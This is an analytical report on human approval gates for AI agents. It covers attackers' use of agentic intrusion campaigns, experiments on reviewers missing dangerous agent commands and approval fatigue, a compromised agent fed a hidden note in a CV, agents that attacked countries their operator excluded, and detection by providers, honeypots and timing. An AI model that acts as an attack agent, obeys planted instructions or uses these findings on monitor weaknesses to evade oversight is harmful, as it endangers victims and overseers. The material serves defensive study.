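A state group may also need permission from above before it enters a foreign government's network. GTG-1002 was well resourced and professionally coordinated, and it seems to have passed its access to other teams, so it probably had some division of authority. Approval gates of this kind would still be needed however much the agents improved, because they enforce who has the authority to decide rather than check the agent's judgment. Someone working alone would not need them, and the lone hacktivist ran some operations with minimal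 supervision. But nobody has published evidence that a superior approved any of GTG-1002's break-ins. The two to ten minutes that Anthropic gives for the operator's part would also be quick for a decision that had to go up a hierarchy, unless that figure excludes waiting time.

### When there are too many victims to review

The last explanation is that the operators had limited attention and used it where it changed the outcome. If so, operators with better agents should use fewer approval gates per victim, because they can attack more victims at once. People would shift to setting up the work and sorting through the results.

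The clearest example is a campaign in August and September 2026. GreyNoise, a company that observes attackers through its own sensor network, tracked a probably Russian-speaking operator who used hundreds of agents to break into installations of PaperCut, a printer management program. The agents compromised at least 440 installations at 395 identified organisations. About half of those installations were in education.

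Only one of the 25 entries in GreyNoise's public timeline is a request for the operator's permission. It came 80 minutes after the work began. Here too, testing came before approval, as the agents had been testing their attack on servers in Africa ten minutes before the request. GreyNoise doesn't say what the permission covered. The first break-in at a real target followed about two and a half hours later, and the main campaign started the next morning.

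That campaign reached 11 organisations in its first 26 seconds. Suppose the operator had reviewed each of the 395 as GTG-1002's operators did, for two to ten minutes:

395 × 2 minutes ≈ 13 hours

395 × 10 minutes ≈ 66 hours

The campaign lasted about 31 hours from launch to the last recorded break-in. In that time, one person could have managed the quickest reviews only by doing little else, and could not have managed the slower ones.

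The operator's time was still scarce after the break-ins. At some victims, days passed between the first access and full control of the network, and GreyNoise attributes the delays only to the operator's inaction. Once an attack resumed, the agents needed between five minutes and about two and a half hours. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a separate investigation of the campaign, concludes that AI mattered most because it reduced the human effort involved.

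Anthropic argues that agents lower the cost of each attack but leave the possible payoff about the same, so more targets become worth attacking, and attackers run more operations with less attention to each. On this view, attackers can drop a human approval step even when the agent has not become more trustworthy.

The best comparisons come from operators who supervised some work and let the rest run unsupervised. GTG-50020 did this with two attack workflows, and the actor Unit 42 described combined an autonomous agent with manual attacks. A chain of command or a general fear of exposure would have affected both parts of each operation. Limited attention explains the split more easily, since an operator can work closely on promising targets and let agents try the others. It is the best single explanation of the 2026 pattern, though an espionage group may well have required human approval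 for other reasons.

### The argument for carrying the lesson over

Companies often require approvals because an auditor, a regulator or a lawyer wants them, and such an approval can stay in place for years without preventing anything. GTG-1002 had none of these pressures. Each approval delayed its work, and it could have removed any that weren't worth the wait. It kept some, which suggests that a few minutes of human judgement still improved the result, even with a very capable agent and an operator in a hurry.

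This argument is most convincing where an attacker and a company want the same thing from a review. Both lose time if an agent acts on a false finding, and both want to know whether a plan will work before they commit to it. That makes the structure of GTG-1002's break-in gate worth copying. The agent investigated, tested its conclusion and wrote up the evidence, and then a person decided whether to take the consequential step. In the database migration, a gate between the rehearsal and the switch to the new database has the same structure.

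Strong incentives don't guarantee good choices, though. In July 2026 the cloud security firm Sysdig announced what it considers the first ransomware attack run by an agent. Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER* quotes Sysdig describing extortion driven "end-to-end by a large language model". Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) points out that the attacker had kept no decryption keys and had no bitcoin address for the ransom, so the victim couldn't have paid and the attacker couldn't have restored the data. A brief review beforehand would have helped this attacker a great deal, but evidently there wasn't one. GTG-1002 was more competent, but it too was trying something new, and its approval gates may have been first guesses.

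### The argument against

An attacker doesn't bear the harm that an agent does between gates. The difference shows up in a simple rule for when a review is worth its cost. Let *p* be the chance that the review prevents a bad action, *L*ₒ the loss this would spare the person running the agent, *L*ᵥ the loss it would spare everyone else, and *c* the cost of the review. Someone who cares only about their own losses adds a gate when

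*p* × *L*ₒ > *c*

Someone who also counts other people's losses adds one when

*p* × (*L*ₒ + *L*ᵥ) > *c*

In an invented example, a review costs $20 a run and prevents a bad action in one run out of 100. The action would cost the operator $500 and other people $50,000. A selfish operator would skip the review, because it prevents an average loss to them of only $5 a run. The review is worth doing if everyone's losses count, because the average loss it prevents is then $505 a run. An attacker's position is more extreme than the selfish operator's, because the victim's loss is often what the attacker wants.

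If an approval gate is worthwhile counting only the operator's own losses, it is also worthwhile when losses to others are counted, as long as the losses and the burden of review are comparable. The gates that attackers keep are therefore some evidence for similar gates in legitimate work. But a company can't conclude that a gate is unnecessary because attackers leave it out, since they may leave out gates that would mainly protect other people. For example, GTG-50020 let agents find and exploit weaknesses in a single run, and the owners of the live systems carried most of the risk.

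Even when an attacker kept an approval gate, how much a company can learn from it depends on why the attacker kept it. A gate against false findings carries over well, because false findings harm companies too. A gate meant to avoid discovery by the police has no counterpart in legitimate work. A gate that reflects a chain of command is useful to a company with a similar division of authority, such as a rule about who may sign contracts. Limited human attention is a reason to have few gates, but it doesn't determine which harms they should guard against.

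Ordinary companies can have a milder form of the same bias. When a company's agent mishandles customer records, the company bears part of the loss through lost business and legal claims, and its customers bear the rest. If managers consider only the company's share when deciding where to require human approval, they too will leave out some approvals that their customers need.

This objection doesn't apply to one lesson from the PaperCut campaign, because it concerns a limit the operator wanted the agents to obey. The operator gave them a list of 28 countries to leave alone. GreyNoise doesn't explain the list, but it starts with Russia and includes 11 of the 15 former Soviet republics, so it was probably meant partly to keep the operator out of trouble in their own region. The agents broke into systems in eight of the listed countries anyway. By GreyNoise's country counts, those eight countries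 had 20 of the 440 compromised installations, including nine in South Africa.

GreyNoise doesn't know why this happened. The agents looked up each target's country in a downloaded database, which may have contained errors, and some of the break-ins may have happened before the operator supplied the list. About one in 22 compromised systems was somewhere the operator had tried to exclude. A company that gives its agent a list of customers not to contact should expect similar failures unless something outside the agent enforces the list.

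### What the known cases can't settle

GTG-1002 is the only case above with an account of each approval. Anthropic says a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises in its September 2026 report. A person presumably also decided when to use a weakness, but Anthropic doesn't describe those decisions individually. Most of the detail about all these operations comes from Anthropic, which sees only what passes through Claude. The PaperCut operator used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so Anthropic could not have detected that campaign.

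The 2025 cases had approval gates and the 2026 cases had few, but this may not be a trend, because the actors, targets and models also differed. A state espionage group went after around 30 chosen organisations, while the PaperCut operator went after whoever ran a particular program. To separate these influences, investigators would need to follow one group over time or compare a group's supervised and unsupervised attacks on similar targets, and nobody has published either kind of study.

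People can disagree even about whether a case had a human gate. Sysdig called its ransomware case fully driven by a model, while Aaron Walton of Expel argues that a human operator still directed the model. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports Google's earlier assessment that it had not seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish. Google had announced one by 16 November. An attack can run without approvals and still depend on a person who built the system, chose the kind of victim and started it.

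The known cases are also all operations that somebody noticed, which can badly bias the sample. Suppose that half of 200 operations have a gate before the break-in, and that investigators discover 10% of those with a gate and 30% of those without. They will know of 10 with a gate and 30 without, and may conclude that three-quarters of operations lack a gate when only half do. The noisy traces in Google's case suggest an error in this direction. The error could go the other way if groups with gates run longer campaigns, giving investigators more time to find them.

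Discovery can also depend on luck. Blackpoint Cyber learned much of what it knows about the PaperCut campaign from a directory the operator left open to the internet. A more careful operator would have left less evidence, and might also have supervised the agents more closely.

Published cases go through a further selection. For a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail about their activities to classify the techniques. That suits a study of techniques, but it leaves out accounts banned before they had done much. It also can't include operators no provider has caught, and how they supervise their agents is unknown.

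## How well human approval stops dangerous actions

A company that requires a person to approve risky actions relies on that person to refuse the harmful ones. GTG-1002's operators had an easier job, because they only had to judge whether an attack was worth continuing. A company's reviewer may have to spot one bad request among hundreds of harmless ones. Several experiments in 2026 tested how often people succeed at similar tasks.

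### One dangerous command in a working session

The largest study was Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Anthropic hired them through a research firm for a coding study, and they worked in an environment set up for it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

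The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the comparison follows from those numbers:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
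| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Human approval adds to a classifier's protection only when people catch commands that the classifier misses, and here the testers rarely did. The classifier alone stopped 937 commands, or 89.0%. Letting either the testers or the classifier stop a command would raise that only to 943, or 89.6%, because the testers refused just six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Had they refused 13.6% of those, they would have caught about 16. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

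The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode's classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Anthropic makes the classifier and published these results to explain why auto mode was becoming the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, which gave them less reason to read commands closely. Engineers protecting their own data might do better, but even at three times the testers' refusal rate, they would refuse only 41% of the dangerous commands.

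Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used. If there were only a few, the 89% may depend heavily on which ones they were. The experiment also scored only dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier test of the classifier found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, but there is no matching figure for the testers.

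### How often users refuse or interrupt

In everyday use, Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans Claude presents.

The rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions reviewers catch. Suppose 1,000 requests include two dangerous ones. A perfect reviewer would reject only those two, or 0.2%. A careless reviewer could reject 30 harmless requests as a matter of taste and approve both dangerous ones, for a rejection rate of 3%. Anthropic reads the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. That may be right, but the rate alone isn't enough to show it.

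Users also have more reasons to reject a plan than a single command. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A plan involves more decisions about what to do, on which users have their own opinions, while a single command mostly involves decisions about how to do it. Plan approval therefore looks like a good time to correct an agent's direction, but the 39% doesn't measure whether people notice a dangerous step in a plan.

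Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.)

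Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it would mean that users who approve actions automatically may still be supervising the agent. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Anthropic doesn't list preventing damage among the common reasons. Users also have to interrupt in time, and the deletion of PocketOS's database took only nine seconds.

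In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not reliably different from the 67% among everyone else. Developers who review code carefully can therefore still approve actions without close review, and some actions, such as reading a file of passwords, leave no trace in the finished code.

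Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users hear of more incidents and face more requests, but most of the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on self-reports, so it can't show what caused the difference.

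Many users avoid approval requests. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. These reports don't show how often agents cause damage, but they do suggest that approval requests fail to protect users who find them tiresome enough to switch off.

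### Approval fatigue

Testers in Anthropic's experiment showed signs of approval fatigue. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Randomizing when the dangerous command appeared would address this problem, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did so.

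Software practitioners describe the same decline. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), participants said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. Software that treats repeated approvals as a sign of trust could therefore permanently allow actions that people approved only out of habit.

Reviewers may also become more lenient toward agents' code over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code submitted by agents to open-source projects. Between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient about all code.

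Yu and colleagues think habituation fits these results best, but they had no direct measure of code quality. If the agents improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more and comment less. The median time before a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, so reviewers may have been busier. The study shows that reviewers' behaviour changed, but it doesn't show that they missed more errors.

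Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI also weakens the skills that good oversight requires. If so, resting between requests would restore reviewers' attention but not their judgement, and companies would need to help them keep practising those skills.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each request makes the next review worse, sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this. An automated guard gives each action a risk score and refers those above a threshold to a reviewer, who gets less reliable as the requests add up:

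r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r(ℓ) is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at request number ℓ, and C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. The chance falls to 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 at the 50th request and stays at 0.2 from the 65th onwards.

The simulation uses 125 proposed actions, chosen to include many hard cases. Dangerous actions run without review if the guard refers too few, but referring too many tires the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrive. With a capacity of 25, the best policy refers 64% of the actions and lets through 42% of the danger, compared with 57% for referring everything.

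| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when everything is referred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No real reviewer took part. Turan assumed the shape of the decline, was the only person to label the actions, and says the claim concerns the general pattern rather than the exact percentages. The best policy still refers most actions to the reviewer because the simulated guard is poor at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. With a more accurate guard, the best policy would probably refer a much smaller share. An attacker can also exploit an overloaded reviewer, who is more likely to approve a harmful request.

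The model assumes better reviewers than Anthropic's testers were. Its reviewer starts out perfect and never catches less than 20% of the danger, while the testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. If real reviewers resemble those testers, fatigue is the smaller part of the problem. Keeping them fresh would raise the share of dangerous actions they refuse from 5% to 17%, but they would still approve the other 83%. Reducing the number of requests therefore isn't enough unless people also read each one differently.

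### Requests that show the consequence

One way to change how people read approval requests is to show them what the action would lead to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Earlier in the run, the agent copied raw invoice rows into a file, which it now asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request itself doesn't show that the file contains raw rows.

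The team divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, and each group saw a different version of the request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
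| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the relevant facts, and the benefit of arranging those facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the plausible effect of the fourth version ranged from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the third to 4 points more. The fourth version did no better than the third when the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, with reviewers approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests under each.

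Reviewers took about twice as long with the better requests as with the short description, and they refused more harmless requests. They refused 14.2% of the harmless ones, or about 28 in every 200. The extra time and mistaken refusals are acceptable at one or two important decisions, but not at every step.

In normal work, fewer than half of all requests are unsafe. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare, so their participants probably did better than reviewers would on an ordinary day. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (scalex.dev) gives similar evidence from 40,000 plays of a game about approving agents' commands. Players missed a third of the threats, even though they had presumably come to look for them.

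Reviewers can't be expected to judge some of the game's commands from their text alone, because the risk depends on the user's computer. One command involved a configuration file that is much more sensitive if the user keeps access keys there. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes running each command in an isolated copy first, so that the approver, in this case an AI model, can judge its actual effects.

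### Do people read flagged requests more carefully?

If a classifier refers only suspicious actions for human approval, people might take each of these rare requests more seriously than one in a long stream. The evidence for that is mixed.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested human approval with people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on all 18 actions. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached.

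The first group blocked 60% of the overreaching actions and the second 54%. People who saw fewer requests, most of which deserved a refusal, did not refuse more often. But 18 actions are too few to cause much fatigue, so the study doesn't show what happens when a classifier spares someone hundreds of requests. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help. In the first group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post about the user's travels.

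A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. Of the 148 that went ahead, 133 did so because the participant approved them when asked. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so a company that relies on one still depends on how well people decide later.

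An explicit alert may help more. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that had been compromised, for example by a hidden note in a job applicant's CV. Participants noticed something odd in 8.6% of cases when they saw only a general warning at the start, and in 25% when an alert interrupted their work at the suspicious output. The paper is inconsistent about the size of its groups, so the exact gain is uncertain.

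The alert worked best where people could easily check the output. The share who noticed the problem rose from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in a travel booking task. Li and colleagues found that people who missed the problem despite the alert often trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the alert as a sign of a well-protected system. These participants were judging an agent's output rather than approving its actions, so the rates may not apply to permission requests.

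### One mistake in 200 actions

The results above make it possible to compare checkpoints on a single task. Suppose the database migration takes an agent 200 actions, and the 150th is an irreversible mistake that deletes the old records before the copy is complete. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- **Action prompts.** Every action needs approval. By the 150th, the engineer refuses 5% of dangerous requests, like Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts.
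- **Classifier.** It blocks 89% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, and the agent can't get round a block.
- **Engineer decides each block.** The engineer sees only what the classifier has blocked, and refuses 17% of dangerous requests, like the testers early in a session.
- **Phase gate.** The agent must stop for approval before the deletion. The engineer refuses a dangerous request between 17% of the time, like those same testers, and 76%, like the best group in Hossain and colleagues' study.
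- **Final review.** The engineer checks the finished work and always finds the mistake.

| Checkpoint | Requests the engineer answers | Chance of preventing the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action prompts | 200 | 5% |
| Classifier whose blocks stand | None | 89% |
| Classifier, with the engineer deciding each block | About 2 | 15% |
| Phase gate | 1 | 17–76% |
| Final review | 1 | 0% |

Action prompts take the most effort and prevent very little. At 16 seconds each, 200 requests take about 53 minutes. If the engineer spent even a quarter of that time on the one request at the phase gate, they could compare the record counts in the two databases. No study has measured how well people do at such a gate, which is why the range is so wide.

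Designers would also have to require approval at the right points. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface are irreversible. If that rate holds for this task, requiring approval for every irreversible action would add about one or two requests to a run of 200 actions.

A final review comes too late for a mistake that can't be undone. When people can still correct an error, checking earlier mainly saves time, because an error that goes unnoticed until the end can force the agent to redo everything that followed it. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes. Tasks took 13.5% less time with checks along the way than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks.

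The third row of the table may be the most surprising, because adding a person makes the classifier much less effective. The mistake is stopped only if the classifier blocks it and the engineer then upholds the block:

0.89 × 0.17 ≈ 0.15

Anthropic's own counts give a similar result. The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, so if they had made the final decision on each block, they would have stopped only 13% of the dangerous commands. Letting either the testers or the classifier stop a command would have prevented 943 dangerous commands, or nearly 90%.

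The 15% figure assumes that the engineer treats a flagged request like any other. It would be 22% if people noticed flagged dangers as often as Li and colleagues' participants did with an alert, 48% at the refusal rate of Yan's second group, and 67% at that of Hossain and colleagues' best group. All of these are below the 89% that the classifier achieves when its blocks are final, because a person who reviews only the blocks, as auto mode's slow check does, can't stop anything the classifier missed.

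Letting a person lift blocks is meant to rescue legitimate work, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, fewer than one in 200 actions would be blocked by mistake. Auto mode is a compromise in which Claude, after a block, usually finds a safer route by itself or asks the user directly for permission.

A person can add protection by reviewing actions that the classifier has allowed. If a phase gate followed the classifier and their errors were independent, the two would prevent the loss 91% to 97% of the time. But Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, so a reviewer who sees only the same command may add almost no protection.

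The reviewer needs information that the classifier lacks. The 89% comes from clearly dangerous commands, whereas a deletion that the engineer asked for at the start may look authorised. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's actions, so it can't detect that the copy is incomplete. In this example the missing information is easy to supply, because the engineer can spot the problem by comparing the two record counts on the screen.

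## Whether sparse supervision exposes an attacker

An attacker who lets an agent work for hours between approvals produces long stretches of machine-speed activity, with a few pauses while a person reads and decides. That pattern alone is weak evidence of an attack, because people who leave agents running on ordinary work produce it too. The agent's actions, especially inside someone else's network, are better evidence.

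### What the provider and the victim can each see

Model providers and the operators of attacked networks each see part of an attack. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that providers can observe activity when someone calls the model, while network operators see it when it reaches their systems.

| | Model provider | Owner of the attacked systems |
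| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator's instructions | Visible | Hidden |
| The agent's actions | Visible when they pass through the provider's model | Visible only as effects on the owner's systems |
| Timing | Of requests to the model | Of connections and commands |
| A human approval | Visible if the operator gives it in the session | At most a pause |
| Attacks on other organisations | Visible if they use the same provider | Hidden |

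Anthropic cited two signs that Claude was working largely alone in the 2025 espionage campaign. Requests arrived at a sustained rate of several per second, and Claude took in far more data than it wrote. Anthropic concluded that Claude was analysing stolen material rather than explaining it to a person.

Both signs show that a machine was doing the work, but not that the work was an attack. An agent moving ten years of customer records overnight would also read far more than it wrote, and it could easily send several requests a second if it ran several subagents at once.

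Reading GTG-1002's tasks didn't immediately reveal the attack, because each task looked legitimate in isolation. After the group's sustained activity exposed it, Anthropic took ten days to map the campaign, banning accounts as it found them. A provider's main advantage is therefore that it can examine many tasks together.

A victim has much less evidence. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender who sees only the requests that reach its systems and the commands that run on them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that pauses at decision points could mean a person is reviewing the agent's output, but they offer no measurements, and pauses can have other causes. GTG-1002's agents worked on several targets in parallel, so an agent that went quiet at one organisation may have been working on another.

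Even a specialist investigating an attack afterwards can misjudge the human role in it. Sysdig first said that a model had fully driven its July ransomware case, but later clarified that a human operator had played a part, according to UC Today's *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered*.

### What set the most dangerous accounts apart

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for features that distinguished the most dangerous of 832 accounts Anthropic had banned. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score sums ratings for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact.

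Neither the number of techniques an account used nor the interface it used was a good guide to its risk score. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so it accounts for only about 7% of the variation. The median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 and scored the maximum of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Four-fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code, and accounts that used only the chat interface, only the programming interface or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles.

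Moving from machine to machine inside a compromised network predicted risk better than any other technique. Only 54 accounts used Claude for this, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of that gap may come from the scoring itself, which gives such work a heavy weight. The technique may also become a less useful sign of risk, since more low- and mid-skill actors used Claude in live operations in the second half of the study.

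Guru and colleagues argue that GTG-1002 stood out because its scaffold linked the stages of an attack and let the model decide what to do next. MITRE ATT&CK has no category for this linking. Its *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* divides the operation into 26 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them familiar steps such as scanning a network or querying a database. It mentions the operator's approval only in the entry on sending data out. Treating linked stages as a warning sign is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from this one campaign.

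Anthropic is developing detection signals for three patterns that ATT&CK doesn't capture well: long sequences of steps the model carries out by itself, the model's decisions about where to go next, and operations the model runs through connected tools. It hasn't published how often these signals flag innocent customers. The 832 accounts can't be used to calculate that rate, because Anthropic had banned all of them.

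Some innocent customers will match this pattern of activity. For example, the agents in Stanford's security test worked inside a live network for up to 16 hours, with the university's permission. Anthropic uses a verification programme for higher-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, so that legitimate testers can continue. The programme depends on knowing who the customer is, which the pattern can't show.

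### How often a flag would be right

Ordinary users of coding agents also supervise them sparsely. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned the checks off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, leaves research agents running overnight and reviews their finished work in the morning.

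Long runs are also getting longer. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

Suppose 90% of malicious sessions and 25% of legitimate ones show the sparse-supervision pattern, and one session in 100,000 is malicious. Only the 25% has a real figure behind it, and sessions that start with checks off are a rough stand-in for sessions with few human decisions. In 10 million sessions, the numbers would be:

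| | Malicious | Legitimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sessions | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Sessions with the pattern | 90 | 2,499,975 |
| Sessions with the pattern and a second sign | 45 | About 1,250 |

A flag based on the pattern alone would be right about once in 28,000 times:

90 ÷ (90 + 2,499,975) ≈ 1 ÷ 28,000

The pattern appears in nearly all the attacks, but it is only 3.6 times as likely in a malicious session as in a legitimate one. Legitimate sessions outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one, so almost all flags would be false alarms. Even if one session in 1,000 were malicious, only about one flag in 280 would be correct.

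The last row of the table adds a second, independent sign that is 1,000 times likelier in attacks. It appears in half of malicious sessions and 0.05% of legitimate ones. Requiring both signs raises the share of correct flags to about 3.5%:

45 ÷ (45 + 1,250) ≈ 3.5%

About 28 of every 29 flagged sessions would still be innocent, which is too many for banning accounts automatically. But human review becomes practical. At ten minutes a flag, checking every session with the first pattern would take about 417,000 hours, while checking only those with both signs would take about 216. However, requiring both signs misses 55 of the 100 attacks.

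The calculation also assumes that the second sign is no more common in legitimate long runs than in other legitimate sessions. Work inside a network may not fit that assumption, because authorised security tests often combine it with long runs. If the second sign appeared in 0.2% of the legitimate sessions with the pattern, only about 0.9% of the flags would be correct.

### Telling an agent from a person by its timing

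Victims can measure how quickly a visitor responds, even though they can't read the operator's instructions. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes an early attempt at this by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so any visit is suspicious. Palisade's version contained text that an AI agent might obey but ordinary attack software would ignore, and it measured response times.

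Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that by early 2026 the honeypot had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts. Fourteen of these, or one in 1.5 million, came from possible AI agents, and both tests confirmed three of the fourteen. The base-rate problem is therefore severe here too. However, the honeypot mostly attracted opportunistic scanning, so its data are weak evidence about attacks on chosen targets.

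Response time was a useful check on the test that used planted instructions. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, an account by the honeypot's creators, describes a visitor who followed the instructions but responded slowly. The creators concluded that the visitor was probably a person who had done what the text asked.

Websites can also look at more than speed. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) recorded 720 visits to shopping websites by twelve people, six conventional bots and three types of agent. Using 40 features of each visit, four classifiers told the groups apart with an average accuracy of 95.8%. The study included too few people and automated set-ups to show how well this would work on the open internet.

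GTG-1002's several operations per second came from many agents working at once, and a single victim might have seen only a few of them. According to Digital Today, Michael Clarke, head of research at Sysdig, cited evidence from a separate intrusion that included sessions from six internet addresses less than a second apart and a planning note among the commands that read, "Let's see what else we can do next." The note is the better clue, because conventional automated attacks can be just as fast.

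*Signals in the Noise* (2026), which draws on interviews with three experts, concludes that timing may catch unsophisticated autonomous threats but is unreliable as a primary method.

Defenders can learn more from what an agent writes. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that require something in return for access, such as a written record of a proposed change. They identified the correct model out of 15 from the answers about 90% of the time. In separate tests, they identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) sets out to identify the model behind a web-browsing agent from the order and timing of its actions.

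These methods identify the software behind an attack, but not how often a person approves its actions. A victim that recognised the model could still connect the two partial views by alerting the model's provider, which could then search its records for the session. This would not work if the attacker ran the model on their own computers.

### Whether a few minutes' delay helps

GTG-1002's operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing a proposed break-in. Whether that delay helps a defender depends on how quickly the defender can respond. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes an experiment on Google Cloud in which software blocked a client that logged in to a decoy. The client's next attempt to export data failed about 0.3 seconds after the login began. In a simulated exercise that Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe, an AI assistant cut a security team's average response time from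 eight hours to 90 minutes.

An automatic defence of this kind doesn't need the extra minutes, and a human team usually needs far more. Suppose a team needs 90 minutes after an alarm, and the agent's remaining work is equally likely to take any time up to four hours. A ten-minute pause changes the outcome only if that work would have taken 80 to 90 minutes, which happens in about 4% of cases.

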